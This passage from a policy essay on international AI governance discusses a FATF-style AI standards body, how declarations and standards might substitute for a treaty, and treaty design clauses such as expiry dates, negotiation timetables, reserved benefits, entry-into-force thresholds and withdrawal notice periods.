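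Trager proposes a standards body that governments could set up within months. His main example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, without inspecting banks itself, and lists the countries that fall short. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because mishandling a risky client can cost them billions in fines. The organisation has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

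An AI body would work similarly. Its members would agree on standards, such as outside safety evaluations and strict oversight of AI systems that develop their successors. The body could check each country's public laws to see whether it had adopted the standards. Members could refuse to buy AI services from countries that had not adopted them, or to sell those countries chips and chip-making equipment. According to a summary of the essay by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Trager would give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decided by consensus, but would start without them if necessary. He accepts that the body could not expose a secret government programme unless it could also track chips and inspect sites. He hopes it would help prepare for a treaty organisation.

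This is a better substitute for a treaty than any summit declaration because non-compliance would have real consequences, but that also makes a later treaty harder to achieve. Suppose the standards body supplied 60 per cent of the limits treaty's benefit instead of 10 per cent. If the rival joined, the net value of ratifying would be 12 − 20 − 5 = −13, and the treaty would fail unless following the standards had also cut C by more than 13 units. Supporters of a treaty could reasonably accept this if the body worked well, but not if the missing 40 per cent was the part that would have detected a secret training run.

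Today's lack of incentive may also not last. A few months before Chernobyl, nothing suggested that a treaty on nuclear accidents would soon be urgent. If an AI disaster suddenly made both powers willing to accept limits, existing institutions could greatly affect whether they agreed on a treaty. These institutions might give negotiators tested standards, or they might let a reluctant government argue that the standards body only needed improvement.

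The FATF's history suggests that the outcome depends partly on what such a body asks countries to do. The FATF has no founding treaty, but its standards include joining several treaties, among them the 1999 convention on the financing of terrorism. Only four states had ratified that convention by 11 September 2001, and about 190 have now. The attacks and the UN Security Council's call for all states to join probably account for most of the initial increase. But the FATF gave governments another reason to ratify, because a country that stayed out could expect a worse assessment. An AI standards body could do the same by making ratification of a future treaty one of its standards.

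### Clauses that could limit substitution

**Expiry dates.** Governments could write a declaration that lapsed after three years unless a treaty replaced it. After that, *s* would be zero and the treaty would regain its full value. The threat to let the declaration lapse is not very credible, however, because governments could quickly renew it at a summit. If they did let it lapse, they might end up with neither a declaration nor a treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 without a replacement.

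An expiry date in the treaty itself may be more useful, since it reduces what states give up by joining. Finke recommends a fixed period and suggests five years. If the parties had not agreed by then on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. He warns that developers who expected it to end would spend the last years preparing to race, so the treaty might also have to restrict those preparations.

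**A commitment to negotiate.** When governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, they also resolved to work towards a protocol on the chemicals that deplete it, if possible by 1987. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The 1968 treaty on nuclear non-proliferation obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but sets no date, and the nuclear powers have still not agreed to disarm. For an AI framework convention, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas suggest listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. A timetable would do little in a body that decides by consensus, because a single government could block agreement past every deadline.

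Finke would reverse the order used for the ozone layer, so that the treaty imposed limits first and set the conditions for lifting them later. This order suits a fast-moving technology better, but governments would have to accept burdensome limits before they knew how long those limits would last.

**Benefits reserved for parties.** A treaty is harder to replace if it offers something non-parties cannot get. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties in the chemicals it controls. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further and would let only parties own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Even a modest benefit could change the result for the principles treaty. If members gained 3 units from access to one another's markets, the net value with a declaration would rise from −2.6 to +0.4.

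If Trager's standards body gave every compliant country access to chips, models and markets, a later treaty could not use that access as an incentive to ratify. The body could avoid this by reserving the most valuable access for states that had ratified. Such benefits would still attract middle powers more than the United States, which already has the best chips and models. China is short of chips and might be interested, but the United States would have to give up its export controls to make the offer.

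A treaty could be written to take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, so that neither would risk being bound alone. In the earlier example, a state that ratified first would bear only the burden K until its rival joined. If the treaty is worth 30 − 20 = 10 units once both are in, ratifying makes sense when 10*v* is greater than 5, so *v* must exceed 0.5 instead of 0.8. With the declaration, *v* must exceed about 0.71 instead of 0.92. This rule protects a state from a rival that stays out, but the treaty would still need inspectors to protect it from a rival that joined and cheated.

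Negotiators could name the two countries or set a threshold for the parties' combined share of computing power. Since China has about 15 per cent, any threshold above 85 per cent would require China to join. Negotiators would have to use shares from a particular date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990 emissions, or the requirement would change as countries bought chips.

The drawback is that each key state gets a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most states have nevertheless stopped testing, so the holdouts already enjoy much of the treaty's benefit.

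An easy exit makes joining a treaty less risky, because a government can leave if it finds the limits unbearable, but also less beneficial, because a rival can leave just as easily. Finke proposes a notice period of four months, which is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers had examined. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

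Exit terms also directly affect how easily norms can substitute for a treaty. If governments can leave a treaty at once, it is not much more binding than a declaration and adds little to an existing one. The notice period has to be long enough for the remaining parties to react before the departing state gains a decisive lead. With American and Chinese developers perhaps six or seven months apart, four months' notice may be enough if inspectors stay until the last day, but far too short if they have to leave when the notice arrives.
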